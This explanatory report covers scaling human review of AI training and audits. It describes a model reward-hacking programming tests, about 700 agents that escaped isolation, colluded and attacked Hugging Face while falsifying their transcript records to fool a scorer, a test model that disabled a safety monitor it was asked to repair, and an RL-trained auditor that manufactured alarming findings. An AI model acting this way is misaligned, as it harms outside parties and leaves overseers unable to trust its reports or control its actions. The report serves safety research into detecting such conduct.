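In a group of 16 answers, a single passing answer gets an advantage of 3.75, while each of 12 passing answers gets 0.56. An undetected cheat therefore affects training most when few other answers pass. Li and colleagues check the passing answers one whole group at a time, starting with the group that has the fewest, until the budget runs out. If three groups have 1, 3 and 8 passes and the budget covers four checks, they check the first two groups but not the third.

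The size of the penalty for cheating also matters. In one of the two experiments, a pass earned 3.5 points and an ordinary failure 0.5. Suppose four of the 16 answers in a group pass by cheating and the rest fail. If the researchers catch those four and score them as ordinary failures, all 16 answers get 0.5 and the model learns nothing from the group. Li and colleagues instead give a caught cheat −2.5 points, as far below an ordinary failure as a pass is above it. The model then learns to avoid the cheat as strongly as it would otherwise have learned to repeat it.

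They tried this on a copy of Qwen3-4B that was cheating in about a quarter of its attempts at programming problems. Checking the groups with the fewest passes first brought cheating close to zero within about ten training steps in all three runs. When the researchers checked groups in random order with the same penalty and budget rule, the model was still cheating in 36 to 52 per cent of attempts near the end of training. Random checking also used about twice as many strict tests, because the budget was a share of the passes and cheating kept the number of passes high. With the milder penalty of 0.5 points, checking the groups with the fewest passes first worked no better than checking at random.

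These results assume that the strict test is reliable and that the model cannot learn to fool it, which would be harder to assume of human reviewers. Starting with the groups that have the fewest passes is not a general rule. Li and colleagues note that earlier research, which aimed to estimate the results of a full check as precisely as possible, favoured groups with more passes.

The reasoning also applies to evaluation, because some mistakes do more damage than others. A time horizon estimate depends heavily on a few very long tasks, so an evaluator with 50 hours of reviewers' time might have reviewers read every success on those tasks first, then a random sample of successes on the short ones.

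### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in involved far more material than people could read. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing whether agents could exploit specified weaknesses in software. Many of the tasks were impossible, and about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages and look for ways to cheat. Roughly 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describe how they worked out what the agents had done.

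The three spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, often many millions of tokens, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. A transcript of one million tokens is about 750,000 words, which takes around 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. One person working full time would need more than 30 years to read 1,300 transcripts of that length.

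The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, many of which managed other agents. This used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, or about $300 per transcript if the message board is ignored. OpenAI supplied the credits free and, Hall and Thompson report, raised the limit on how fast the investigators could use them from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. An outside team without OpenAI's cooperation would have had neither the free credits nor the higher limit.

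The AI analysts produced well over 1,000 pages of findings, which were hard to follow and often failed to highlight what mattered most. Wijk and colleagues checked as much as they could by hand, but a message or a line of reasoning rarely made sense without a lot of context. They didn't notice some of the analysts' errors for some time, and they expect that others remain. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, so the published account may be too charitable to the agents.

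GPT-5.6 Sol was an awkward choice for the analysis, because about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were running the same model. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected one. They believe a person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but say an investigation like this would have been infeasible in six days without AI.

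Human judgement seems to have achieved the most for the effort when the investigators used it to test the evidence as a whole. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the action in their transcripts that had produced each one. From the results, they estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity there. This kind of check takes about the same amount of work whether the board holds 60,000 messages or 6 million.

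The investigators also found that some of the records were false. In at least 96 transcripts, an agent had run a different command from the one on record. One command should have printed "REAL" but returned "SPOOFTEST". The agents had developed this trick to fool a scorer they expected to read their transcripts, but Gans and Holden point out that OpenAI's grader did not check the transcripts. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Reviewers who suspect this kind of tampering need a second record that the agent could not reach, and comparing the two adds to the cost of review.

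A monitor that scored each transcript separately would have missed much of what happened. One transcript might show an agent crashing its own task for no apparent reason. A reader would learn only from the messages that another agent had recruited it to run a risky experiment for the benefit of the rest. In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues argue that judges that read one record at a time generally miss such failures, and that simply having an AI agent search a large collection doesn't scale well. Wijk and colleagues got around the scaling problem largely by spending more.

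### Audits with a known answer

Nobody can say how many of the analysts' findings about the Hugging Face break-in were wrong, because the correct answers aren't known. In January 2026, Anthropic ran a test in which they were. One person, working with an automated auditor that put models through invented situations, had to find out which models were saboteurs, and identified all three test models. One model, asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, had changed the monitor's functions to return empty results, so it could no longer detect anything. In another transcript, a model's reasoning referred to its hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic.

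This was a much easier job than the one at OpenAI. The auditor could create a new situation whenever something looked suspicious, whereas Wijk and colleagues had only records of what had already happened. Anthropic says the main limitation is that the sabotage was open, since a model that quietly did slightly worse work would be harder to catch. Three models is also a very small sample, since a method that catches only half of all saboteurs would still catch all three one time in eight.

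Developers can improve automated auditors through training, but an auditor trained by reinforcement learning can game its reward like any other agent. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) first rewarded an auditor for how concerning its findings were, and then for identifying a behaviour they had planted in the model it was investigating. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings, or to announce conclusions it had not established. A human reviewer would have had to investigate each of these and would have found nothing.

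Rewarding the better of two investigations of the same model proved harder to exploit. Rosu and Wang also had to include models with nothing planted in them, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms. In the best version, these models made up half of the training. After this training, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, matched the larger Claude Opus 4.6 as an auditor and almost never raised a false alarm.
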